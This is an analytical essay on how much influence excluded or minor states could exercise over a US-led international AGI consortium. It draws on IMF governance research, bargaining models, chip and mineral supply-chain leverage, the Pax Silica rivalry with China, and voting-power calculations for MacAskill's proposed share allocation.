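Stone's main case is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble and usually attaches conditions. The United States first demanded these conditions and pushed them through over the other members' objections. It held only about 17% of the votes in the period Stone studied, but *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) explains how it could still control decisions. The Executive Board almost always votes unanimously, and its members cannot amend a loan because the staff have already negotiated it with the borrower. Whoever influences the proposal before it reaches the board therefore influences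 the result. The United States is well placed to do this because it has more diplomats and better information than other members, and the Fund's headquarters are in Washington.

Stone tested this on the Fund's records of loan conditions from 1992 to 2002. He measured how many areas of policy the conditions covered, which is a better measure of how intrusive a programme is than the number of conditions. If Washington uses the Fund to do favours, it should intervene to reduce conditions only for countries that matter to it, and only when they badly need the money, since a government would not waste its influence in Washington on a minor loan. He estimated how much each borrower needed the Fund using a statistical model of which countries enter its programmes.

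The data supported all of these predictions. In ordinary countries at ordinary times, the staff had broad authority and adjusted loan conditions to local politics. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* extends the tests to the size of loans and the enforcement of conditions, and follows the crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina between 1994 and 2001. Steinwand and Stone's *The International Monetary Fund* (2007) reviews the quantitative research and finds substantial evidence that major shareholders influence every stage of lending.

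Later work makes the American role look less certain. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics* (Copelovitch and Powers 2021), a conference paper on IMF lending, shows that the usual finding depends heavily on one measure, how closely a country's votes in the UN General Assembly match those of the United States. Between 1981 and 2017, the correlation between a borrower's distance from the United States on that measure and the size of its loan was −0.07. Distance would therefore explain about half of one per cent of the variation in loan size. The correlation between distance and the number of conditions was −0.03, so more distant countries faced, if anything, very slightly fewer conditions.

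These simple correlations do not refute Stone, who expects favours only for a few important countries in serious trouble. The American effect sometimes reversed when Copelovitch and Powers measured closeness by shared treaties or membership of international organisations, which is more damaging to his argument. They conclude that American influence is mixed at best and depends on the United States sharing interests with the Fund's other major shareholders.

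Those shareholders may be restraining the United States, or they may simply want the same things. Either way, a small borrower's vote makes little difference. Copelovitch and Powers add that the United States exerts much of its influence outside the Fund, for example through central-bank credit lines and direct rescues. A dominant founder with its own AI companies and intelligence agencies would also have many ways to act outside a consortium.

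Stone's framework suggests that an AGI consortium would be easy to override. He expects more informal control where power is very unequal, and where officials have wide discretion and decide in private. Courts are harder to manipulate because judges must give legal reasons. The World Trade Organization was the standard example for years, but the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals.

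The IMF may even be too favourable a comparison. Only some of its loans involve an urgent American interest, so the formal rules still govern much of its business. In an AGI consortium, almost every decision about what to train, whom to supply and when to release a model could affect national security. If Washington took control whenever it had an urgent interest, it would control most decisions, leaving the other members to vote on matters such as the budget and hiring rules.

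### A reform that waited for Congress

Most IMF members also wanted to change the distribution of votes when they agreed in 2009 to triple the fund's resources in response to the financial crisis. Much of the money came from Europe, Japan and China. As Stone points out, the increase took the form of credit lines and not quotas, the shares that carry votes, so countries that wanted more influence did not get it in return for their money.

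In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a correction that would double the quotas and move more than 6% of them to emerging and developing countries, making China the third-largest shareholder. American officials had helped to negotiate it. But changes to quotas or to the Fund's charter need 85% of the votes, and Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that the United States is the only country that can block them alone. All the other members together held about 83%, so they could not bring the package into force without the United States.

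Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. For most of those five years, governments representing the great majority of the world's people had agreed to a change that they could not carry out. They could not easily bargain for it, because the US administration already supported it and the obstacle was Congress, which had no obligation to them. The reform did not even threaten American control, since it left the United States with about 16.5% of the votes, enough to keep its veto.

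The delay did hurt Washington. China proposed its own Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, and Britain and other American allies joined despite objections from the Obama administration. Forethought puts Britain's share of the votes there at about 3% and the Dutch share at about 1%, so neither country joined in order to dominate it. American officials warned Congress that the delay was damaging the country's standing. Their warnings may have changed some minds, but it is hard to tell because Congress finally gave its approval as part of a large year-end spending bill. If legitimacy did move Congress, it took five years to produce a concession in which the United States gave up very little.

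### Compliance with undemanding rules

Throughout those five years, the United States broke none of the Fund's rules. A study of compliance would have given it full marks.

Some scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than good management, such as clear rules and technical help. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted most of the facts but rejected the conclusion, because states often choose to write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

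They therefore proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement demands a larger sacrifice, so states are more tempted to break it and the threatened punishment must be greater. Suppose that partners can impose a loss of 10 units on a founder that breaks a rule. That threat will deter the founder from breaking a rule when it would gain 3 units by doing so, but will not deter it when it would gain 50. Years of compliance with the first rule would therefore be almost no evidence that the founder would comply with the second.

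A consortium could easily build this kind of record. In its first years it might set safety tests that American companies already ran and promise partners access to models that those companies already sold them. Officials could truthfully report full compliance. The first deep rule might not apply until the project had built something that Washington badly wanted to use at once.

Shallow rules can give states practice and information that help them write deeper ones later, as Jervis would expect, so the selection problem does not show that rules never work.

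### What legitimacy costs the founder

Defenders of shared institutions can accept much of this and still reply that the founder's need for legitimacy gives other states some influence. If dominance is easier when other states accept it, the founder has a reason to keep their acceptance, which they can withdraw.

Martha Finnemore developed this reply in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009), which asks why the United States often failed to get its way even though no other country came close to it in power. Legitimacy depends on the judgement of others, so a dominant state cannot produce it alone. The state has to share some authority with institutions that may later act in ways it dislikes. It also has to justify itself by general principles, and other states notice when it breaks them. Finnemore thinks some hypocrisy helps leaders reconcile their ideals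 with their interests, but too much makes other states less willing to defer.

Frank Schimmelfennig found a case in which such principles seem to have influenced powerful states. *The Community Trap* (2001) examines why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Several members expected to lose money or influence, and the candidates had very little to bargain with. Association agreements had already given the existing members most of the trade benefits they wanted. But western governments had said for decades that their community stood for a united, democratic Europe. Supporters of enlargement invoked that commitment, and the reluctant members could not openly refuse without discrediting themselves. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment.

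Eight of these countries joined in 2004, so this is an unusually good precedent for excluded states with little power. Even so, the older members protected themselves by keeping the right to restrict workers from the new member states for up to seven years and by starting farmers there on a quarter of the normal direct payments. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova (2003) also argued that enlargement served the long-term interests of the existing members. If they are right, the rhetoric may have mattered less than it seemed. Some powerful members, Germany above all, also wanted enlargement from the start, so the candidates did not have to trap a single dominant state by themselves.

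Stone also treats legitimacy as a limit. The bargain he describes between weak and strong states lasts only while the weak expect to do better inside the institution than outside it, so the leader cannot override the rules too often. He thinks the United States has already done so too often at the IMF, which lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. But poor countries in a crisis kept borrowing from the IMF because they had few other lenders. Their disapproval did Washington some harm, but much less than their leaving the IMF would have.

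Entrapment should work best when the founder has made a specific public promise and others can see whether it has been kept. The draft treaty from Forethought commits members not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and says that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. An excluded state could quote either promise in a dispute. The commitment to give countries "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" would be harder to use, because the founder could call almost any share fair.

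The founder also has to need the people it would offend, who may include its own citizens. MacAskill thinks that top American researchers might hesitate to work for a government project, and that foreign researchers might grow nervous about helping the United States become wholly dominant. Scientists who joined because of a promise could resign if the founder broke it, and the US government might take that more seriously than a protest from a government with no chips. The threat of resignation would lose its force once AI could do their research.

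Secrecy weakens this constraint. Suppose that breaking a promise would gain the founder 10 units, but that it would lose 30 through lost trust if others found out. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected loss is 15 and the founder does better to keep its word. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is only 6 and the founder does better to break it. The secrecy likely to surround an AGI project would keep that chance low. The founder could also exploit the delay between a breach and the loss of trust, if the breach gave it an advantage that nobody could later reverse.

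A charge of hypocrisy only hurts a government that still claims to hold the principle it is accused of breaking. If Washington had presented the consortium as a project for all humanity, other states could use those words to embarrass it. They could not do this if the president had said openly that the consortium existed to keep America ahead.

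## The view that voice is worth only what a state can withhold

On a third view, other states' influence depends almost entirely on what the United States needs from them. Nobody can shame a president who says openly that the consortium exists to keep America ahead, but that president may still need Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips and foreign customers. A seat or a vote may reflect the influence those needs give other states, but it adds very little to it.

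### The threat to leave

Albert Hirschman wrote *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) after puzzling over why Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though trucks competed with them for freight. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks. Their departure barely hurt the railways, which could rely on public money, but it removed the customers most likely to complain.

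Leaving therefore puts pressure on an organisation only if it would be worse off without those who leave. Hirschman argues that complaints also work better when the people complaining could go elsewhere. A founder that needed nothing from a member could ignore that member's complaints and might even be glad to lose a critic. Hirschman observed that some Latin American governments were similarly happy for their opponents to go into exile.

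Some things are also impossible to leave completely. Parents who take a child out of a bad state school still live among the people it educates. A country that left an AGI consortium would still live in a world with AGI, and would know less about it than before. Its threat to leave would be hard to believe unless it would lose little by leaving or had somewhere better to go.

The founder can leave too. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), the political scientist Erik Voeten modelled bargaining in the UN Security Council when a superpower could act without the Council's approval. A simple version shows how this affects a veto. Suppose policies run from 0 (no change) to 10 (what Washington wants), and a state with a veto prefers 2. If its veto keeps the policy at 0, the state will accept nothing beyond 4, because it would prefer no change to anything further.

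Now suppose Washington can bring about 8 by acting alone, though the drawbacks of doing so are as bad for it as losing 2 steps on the scale. It will reject any compromise below 6. The other state will accept anything up to 8, because blocking the resolution no longer stops the action. The state has the same veto as before, but the veto is now worth at most the 2 steps that Washington would lose by acting without its consent. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without a Council resolution, knowing that Russia would have vetoed one.

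Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) argues that institutions give way to dissatisfied members when those members have good alternatives, and that whether they do depends largely on the work the institution does. He compares the International Monetary Fund with the World Bank, which has nearly the same members and a similar system of weighted votes. A country can get development aid from many places besides the World Bank, but it has few sources of emergency credit besides the IMF. The World Bank adjusted faster when Japan grew rich. Japan became its second-largest shareholder in the mid-1980s, but reached second place at the IMF, jointly with Germany, only in the early 1990s.

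An AGI consortium would probably be closer to the IMF. Few countries could afford to build an alternative, and under MacAskill's plan the members promise not to train frontier models outside the project. They would give up the alternatives that, on Lipscy's account, might later win them a larger say.

### What a partner can bargain for

Suppose a joint project is worth 100 units. The founder and one partner divide it so that each gets what it could get alone plus half the gain from cooperating. If the founder could get 80 alone and the partner 5, cooperation adds 15. The partner receives 5 plus 7.5, or 12.5, and the founder keeps 87.5.

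| Situation | Founder alone | Partner alone | Gain from cooperating | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder can manage fairly well by itself | 80 | 5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| The partner can cut off an essential supply | 50 | 5 | 45 | 27.5 |
| The founder has stockpiled that supply | 94 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| The partner's absence costs the founder nothing | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The partner more than doubles its share when it can cut off something essential, but loses nearly all of that advantage once the founder has a stockpile. In the last row, the partner gets only what it would have had anyway. Most excluded states are probably in this position, whatever votes the consortium's rules give them.

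A partner can also gain by improving its own alternative. Raising that alternative from 5 to 15 in the first row would increase the partner's share from 12.5 to 17.5. The share rises by half a unit for each unit the partner adds to its own alternative or can take from the founder's.

So far the supply cut has cost the partner nothing, which is unrealistic. If it costs 10 units in lost sales, the partner's figure drops to −5 and its share falls from 27.5 to 22.5. At a cost of 30, the share is back at 12.5, so the partner gains nothing from the threat. At 40 the share is 7.5, and the partner would have done better not to make the threat. In this model a threat helps only if carrying it out would hurt the founder more than the partner. The founder can therefore protect itself by making a supply cut more harmful to the partner, for instance by hinting that it might respond by withdrawing its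 troops.

An equal split also assumes that both sides can wait equally long for a deal. A founder racing China might be in more of a hurry, which would help the partner.

The founder can provide the partner's share as money, cheap access or votes. It would probably prefer to give money, since a veto might harm its interests far more later. A state with strong leverage could therefore get a generous benefit guarantee but no power to constrain the founder.

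Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to get the United States to join an international project, from withholding chip-making equipment to starting a rival programme. MacAskill concedes that many of them seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. This argument is reasonable, but it also suggests that weak threats would secure only small concessions.

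### Machines, chips and minerals

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries, the AI chips already in data centres would keep working, and chip factories could keep running until their machines needed parts or servicing that only ASML provides. The Dutch could therefore do serious damage over a few years, but not much in a few weeks.

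Using this power would harm the Netherlands as well as other countries. Many of ASML's machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a cutoff aimed at the United States would hit those countries first. ASML would lose some of its biggest customers, and Washington could retaliate by stopping exports from the company's San Diego subsidiary, which makes the machines' light sources. The Netherlands also relies on American help to deter Russia. So far, the Dutch government has used this power mainly on Washington's side, keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 after American lobbying.

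Stopping the supply of finished chips would have a faster effect. Data centres under construction would soon be short of processors, though processors already installed would run for years. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But Taiwan depends on American weapons, and perhaps on American intervention, to defend itself against a Chinese attack. South Korea and Japan host American troops and rely on American nuclear protection.

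Belfield himself doubts that this leverage would survive an American threat to withdraw that protection. To keep it, the East Asian allies would have to pay for their own defence or rely on Britain and France to protect them, and he finds both unlikely. Carrying out its threat could easily hurt Taiwan more than Washington. MacAskill also lists a threat to sell the chips to China instead, but that would strengthen the country Taiwan fears most.

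Joining the consortium could also weaken the chip suppliers' bargaining position. MacAskill's reasons for Washington to sign include guaranteed priority access to chips, firm commitments to supply a certain number, and larger production at ASML and TSMC. Each would make a later cut-off less damaging. In the bargaining example, the partner would help the founder move from 50 towards 94.

China's use of rare earths is the clearest recent case of a threat that worked. China refines most of the world's supply, which many electronic and military products need. In October 2025 it announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths. Within weeks, the United States suspended for one year a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China suspended its controls in return. China had no seat or vote in the American decision. It also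 did not depend on the United States for its defence, and it was close to a monopoly supplier.

Few other mineral producers have those advantages. Kazakhstan does not rely on American troops, but Washington could buy many of the same minerals elsewhere. New mines and refineries take years to build, so a near-monopoly can last for some time, though the United States is already trying to shorten that period. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a planned $250 million American fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, but reports finding no record of how much of the money Congress had approved or officials had spent.

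### People, customers and a rival project

Britain and Canada could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. But their researchers might stay in California and apply for American citizenship, and a democratic government would find it hard to punish them. Even a successful ban would lose its effect once AI could do the research. Both countries also depend on intelligence from the United States, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry American Trident missiles. Britain and Canada would probably gain more by offering their talent than by withholding it.

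Access to its customers is the one thing almost every country could withhold. The European Union or India could close its market to AI products from an American-led project. Washington would care, because the official case for Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, included making American systems the global default when it was presented at a Hudson Institute event. A ban could remain effective for as long as the project needed foreign revenue. It would not directly threaten the defence of India, which has no alliance with the United States, but many European governments would have to consider how Washington might respond within NATO.

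A ban would also hurt the country that imposed it, because its companies would lose tools that their competitors could still use. And the founder may care less about sales than about security. In June 2026, the US government chose to give up some foreign customers. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) report in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6.

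Washington later lifted both restrictions. The lost revenue may have been one reason, but the episode at least shows that Washington will sometimes do to its own companies what a foreign market ban would. It also shows that Washington can withhold things from other states, just as they can from it. The 15 countries had built nothing that gave them a right to the model, and an order from Washington was enough to end their access.

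The remaining peaceful source of leverage is a rival project. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chip-making with other allies' researchers and cheap electricity. Even if it never caught up, it could slow an American project relative to China's by keeping those resources for itself. He cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, or roughly €14–20 billion a year. The European Future AI Lab is starting with about one-hundredth of that €100 billion.

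A serious rival project would give its members a lasting alternative, so it might be the best of these levers if they could afford it. But it would take years to build, and the same East Asian members would need American protection throughout. Belfield calls it very much a second-best option, since allies would much rather join the American project. MacAskill suggests a cheaper version, in which democracies buy as many chips as they can and promise to use them only in an international project. This wouldn't require a frontier laboratory, but American companies design most of those chips and the US government controls their export.

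Some of the other threats MacAskill discusses would endanger everyone if carried out. A rival group could threaten to race faster with fewer safety checks, or to sell its model weights to China. He also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. A nuclear-armed adversary might make such threats credibly, but it is hard to imagine Canada or the Netherlands doing so.

### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

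Many of the countries that hold these levers already belong to Pax Silica. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group after its June 2026 summit. The members listed in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) include the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, the four chip-supply states that MacAskill would make founders of his consortium. Canada, another of his proposed founders, is not a member, and Bean reports that its absence is a common criticism of the group.

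The US government openly treats the supply chain as a source of power. According to New India Abroad, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them. Partner countries could likewise see their own machines and minerals as a source of power.

They have not yet turned that power into control. On 15 November, ten governments signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times describes five proposed working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, secure industrial sites and AI adoption, and reports that much of the funding and implementation is undecided. A place in one of these groups would be consultation at most. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*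 (Combs, 2026) lists Japan, South Korea, India and Britain among the signatories, but not the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan or Kazakhstan.

This might show that the partners' leverage is weaker than it looks. Or they may be saving it, since no government has yet proposed a consortium in which they could demand a veto. Successful threats are also hard to detect, because nobody has to carry them out.

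These countries can instead join China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which grew from 29 members in July to 38 in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). That same month, a draft State Department letter telling 35 partners to choose between the two sides became public. Countries that joined Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American one, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Washington hoped this would keep resources from China.

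Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter, and no public report by early December showed that it had. But partners could know what Washington expected without receiving the letter, because the State Department made the same point publicly. In October it told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune published as *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while supporting a competing vision.

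Competition between two coalitions should help an uncommitted country. In the bargaining example, suppose China's coalition offers the partner 15, when it could get only 5 alone. The partner's share of a deal with the American founder then rises from 12.5 to 17.5. But if the deal obliges the partner to cut its ties with China, and the Chinese offer does not remain open, its alternative falls back to 5 and it can expect only 12.5 the next time the two sides negotiate. The country has the most leverage just before it chooses, so it would need to secure lasting rights then, not just promises of future cooperation.

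Kazakhstan has tried to avoid choosing between the American and Chinese initiatives, joining Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reported on 22 October that Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to belong to both. The approach seems to be working. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, and has agreed a package worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip designer Nvidia, to build data centres. Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Kazakh officials cited in the Fortune story.

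Kazakhstan also depends heavily on the United States, the side that wants it to choose. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that the American company Meta published. If Washington forced a choice, Kazakhstan could lose the new chips, while Washington would lose one of several possible suppliers of minerals. Kazakhstan has so far succeeded in winning investment, but neither coalition has given it a say in how American or Chinese companies build or use their best models.

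Poorer countries with no special minerals may do better with China. Kyle Chan, a Brookings scholar quoted in the Fortune story, points out that China has to court third countries because it is building a new coalition, whereas the United States already has a strong network of allies. A small country's signature has some value to China because it makes the coalition larger. But that value probably falls with each new member, so the 100th country to sign could expect much less than the tenth.

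The competition between the United States and China could also end. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put both on a two-member council. If they agreed on who could train advanced models, they might no longer compete for other countries' support. A country might be safer under such an agreement but have less bargaining power than it had during the rivalry.

### Models that anyone can download

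A state may need the founder less if it can use an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. A government that runs such a model on its own computers does not need permission to keep using it, so nobody could have withdrawn it with an order like the one in June.

Chinese open models have made rapid gains on the proprietary systems of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If they were only a few months behind, the delay would hardly matter for most everyday work, such as translating a ministry's documents or improving its tax forms. Cybersecurity is different, because an attacker with a better model may find weaknesses that the defender's model misses. A country that relied on open models could have plenty of useful software and still be vulnerable to the founder.

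The same delay also matters more when progress is faster. If some measure of ability doubles every 12 months, a model three months behind has about 84% of the leader's ability, and one six months behind has about 71%. If the measure doubles every four months, those figures fall to about 59% and 35%. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore treat the pace of progress and the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives as separate questions for middle powers, the countries with real resources but far less power than the United States or China.

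If the US government restricted the strongest systems, as it did in June, open models could be further behind than the public knew. Excluded states would also need enough chips to run open models, and many would have to get those chips from American companies.

The supply of new open models may not last either. Most of the best ones come from China, and Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. A country could keep the weights it had already downloaded, but they would fall behind newer models. A successful consortium could end the supply more directly. Under MacAskill's plan, non-members in good standing give up frontier training, and releasing the project's own weights is a major decision put to a vote of its members.

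Open models therefore improve a state's alternative but do little to weaken the founder's. In the bargaining example, they might raise the value of the partner's alternative from 5 to 15 and its share from 12.5 to 17.5. They would help Brazil or Kenya refuse a poor offer of access, but neither country could use them to stop the founder from deploying a dangerous system.

### Acting together

Brookings's optimism about middle powers depends on their acting together. Forethought likewise wants allies to form a coalition before they talk to the United States, because together they would have more bargaining power and could be a more meaningful check on it.

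How much a coalition adds depends on what its members supply. The Netherlands and Taiwan supply different things, and the founder needs both at once, so either country could do damage alone. They would need a coalition mainly to withstand retaliation. If Washington put tariffs on Dutch goods, for example, Japan and South Korea could refuse to take over the business the Dutch had lost. But refusing would expose them to the same American pressure over defence.

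States that supply the same thing need to cooperate more closely. Suppose either of two mineral producers could meet all the founder's needs. If only one stops selling, the founder loses nothing. If both stop, its figure falls from 80 to 50, and the two producers together gain 15, or 7.5 each. But the founder can offer one of them 8 to keep selling. That producer gains more than it would by holding out, the founder saves 7, and the other producer gets nothing extra.

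Any large group of excluded states would have this problem, whether it withheld minerals, training data or access to its markets. A public agreement with penalties for leaving might help, but the members would have to impose them on each other while Washington offered rewards for defecting. The draft letter is a mild version of the same tactic, since it has each country choose separately.

Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to look for a place in the supply chain that others depend on. They think this would be valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where progress is fast and the leaders are far ahead. But such a position can take a long time to build. They trace Taiwan's present importance to its investments in semiconductors in the early 1980s. A country that starts now may not have an essential product before somebody builds AGI. After that, the founder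 would have less reason to keep any promise it had made to get such a product.

The columnist Gideon Rachman is more doubtful. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November, a summit he found chilling even though it produced no significant agreement.

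His doubts are strongest where the United States provides a country's defence. The resources Belfield would pool are real, but several of their owners could not withhold them from Washington for long without risking something more important. Brookings may still be right that middle powers can keep a choice of suppliers by working together. That would be useful to them, but it takes much less power than making the United States delay or change an AGI project.

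A strong coalition might also do little for the states outside it. Japan and the Netherlands would be bargaining for their own seats and profits, and once they had founding places they would share in the consortium's monopoly. They could ask Washington to give Kenya or Bangladesh a real vote, but they would have to use some of their own leverage to get it. Countries with nothing to withhold from the founder would usually have no way to pressure Japan and the Netherlands into doing so.

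## Whether the proposed votes could change a decision

A country with nothing to withhold would have to rely on its votes. Only MacAskill's plan includes enough numbers to work out what those votes could do. He allocates votes by share, giving the United States 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. He reserves another 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% for sale. MacAskill sets the shares and thresholds but doesn't work out which groups could win a vote, so the calculations below are not his.

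Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) defends this arrangement as faster and more feasible, and assumes that the United States would not accept less influence. Major decisions, which Forethought's draft treaty text lists, need a two-thirds majority. They include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the values it may give the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

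For a major decision, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The other founders hold 15, which brings the total to 67%. Later buyers and non-members together hold 33%, and blocking a decision takes slightly more than 33.3%, so they would lose even if every country outside the founding group, including China, voted no. They could block a decision if MacAskill had given the founders one point less and put that point up for sale. Nothing in his note suggests that he meant to leave them just short.

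Even with the other founders' support, outsiders could only block decisions. All the members except the United States together hold 48% of the votes, which is too little to pass anything. Enforcing the consortium's agreements counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty for its own violations.

### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) gives the example of a committee whose three members have 1, 3 and 3 votes. If a motion needs 4 votes, any two members can pass it, so all three are equally powerful. If it needs 5, the member with one vote can never change the result.

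Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their method, the members join the yes side one at a time, in random order, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of possible orders in which it is pivotal. With *n* members there are *n*! orders, so four members can join in 24 ways.

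Suppose the consortium's members vote as four blocs: the United States, the other founders, the buyers and the countries with reserved shares (the reserve). The reserve is never pivotal on a major decision. It and the United States together have only 62% of the votes, which is too few to pass a motion, and if either of the other blocs joins them, the motion would pass without the reserve. Only the order in which the other three blocs join matters, and there are six possible orders. The United States is pivotal in the four where it comes second or third, and the bloc that follows it is pivotal in the two where it comes first. The United States therefore has an index of 2/3, the other founders and the buyers have 1/6 each, and the reserve has 0.

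The United States' founding allies have 15% of the votes and the buyers have 23%, but the two groups have equal power because either can give the United States the votes it needs to pass a major decision. The United States could pass one with the buyers' votes even if all its founding allies objected. If China bought the whole 23%, the United States and China could pass major decisions on their own.

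Luxembourg is the usual real-world example of votes without power. From 1958 to 1972 it had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, and many decisions needed 12. The other members had four votes or two, so their totals were always even and Luxembourg's single vote could never turn 11 into 12. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) adds two qualifications. First, some decisions also needed the approval of four of the six countries, and Luxembourg could be the fourth if Germany, France and Italy agreed. Second, if Luxembourg voted as a bloc with Belgium and the Netherlands, and the three settled their position by majority, its voting power index would rise from 0 to 0.1.

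Countries with reserved shares would gain much less by joining the buyers than they would if the buyers and the other founders voted together. The countries and the buyers would have 33% of the votes, and the United States could still turn to the other founders. The buyers and the other founders hold 38%, which is enough to block any decision. But those founders would then be using their votes to help outsiders limit a monopoly from which the founders profit.

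A larger reserve could even help the United States. Suppose MacAskill raised it from 10% to 15% and sold only 18%. The reserve would gain power because it could bring the American total to 67%. But the United States would then have three possible partners instead of two and could choose the one that demanded least in return. Its power index would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, and each of the others would have 1/12. O'Neill and Peleg found the same effect in a four-member body, where guaranteeing the smallest member a minimum vote also increased the power of the largest.

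### When a founder dissents

The founders would not always vote together. If they split their 15% equally, each would have about 1.9%, so one dissenter would reduce the American side to 65.1%. Outside votes could then decide the outcome.

This gives outsiders less power than it seems to, because the United States would need only another 1.5 points. To block the decision, countries holding more than 95% of the outside votes would have to refuse, or 78% if four founders dissented and 56% if all eight did. Outsiders would have their best chance of blocking a decision when many founders already opposed it.

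A single medium-sized buyer could supply the missing 1.5 points, but countries with reserved shares could do so only in large groups. MacAskill divides half the reserve equally among countries and half by population. If 120 countries with a combined five billion people shared it, Kenya would have about 0.1% of the votes. Washington would need around fifteen countries with that share, and each would know that another could take its place.

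The United States could also pay them for their votes. It controls ordinary decisions, which would probably include much of the budget, so it could offer contracts or cheap access in return. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) finds that when financial contributions buy votes, large economies can steer an organisation's resources towards preferred partners.

A more general calculation replaces the blocs with many small, independent voters who together hold the 48 points outside American control. The United States is pivotal if the others have gathered at least 14.7 of those points before it joins, which gives it an index of about 69%. The others share the remaining 31% roughly in proportion to their votes, with about 15% going to the buyers, 10% to the other founders and 6% to the reserve.

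The reserve therefore has little or no power, depending on how often the founders disagree. They share an interest in the monopoly, so they might agree on most questions that matter to excluded states, such as the price of access. They might disagree more about safety or the location of data centres.

MacAskill does not say how the eight would divide their shares. If they divided them by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%. If New Zealand dissented, the American side would still have 66.8%, enough to win.

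### Shares that may not count

MacAskill lets companies buy some of the 23% but gives them no votes, and he plans to sell the shares in stages. He does not say whether unsold and company-held shares count towards the total. If they do not, and no country has bought any, only 77 points remain. The United States would hold 52 of these, or 67.5%, and could make even the major decisions alone.

It would keep that power until other countries had together bought more than one percentage point. Because the sale comes in stages, the consortium might well begin this way, while it was choosing a company to build AGI and setting limits on the AI's values.

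The opposite reading would weaken the United States. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) discusses rules that require a fraction of all members instead of a fraction of the votes cast. Under such a rule, a share that nobody can vote has the same effect as a vote against. The reserved 10% raises a similar problem because it may carry no votes.

The table shows how much these details matter. It assumes that a major decision needs only two-thirds of the shares and that the eight other founders hold equal shares.

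| Shares that can vote | Shares in the total | What the United States needs for a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 100 | 14.7 more points from anyone |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | Nobody |
| All except the reserved 10 points | 90 | 8 more points from anyone |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 67 | Nobody |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 100 | At least three other founders, even with the whole reserve |
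| Only the founders' 67 points | 100 | Every other founder |

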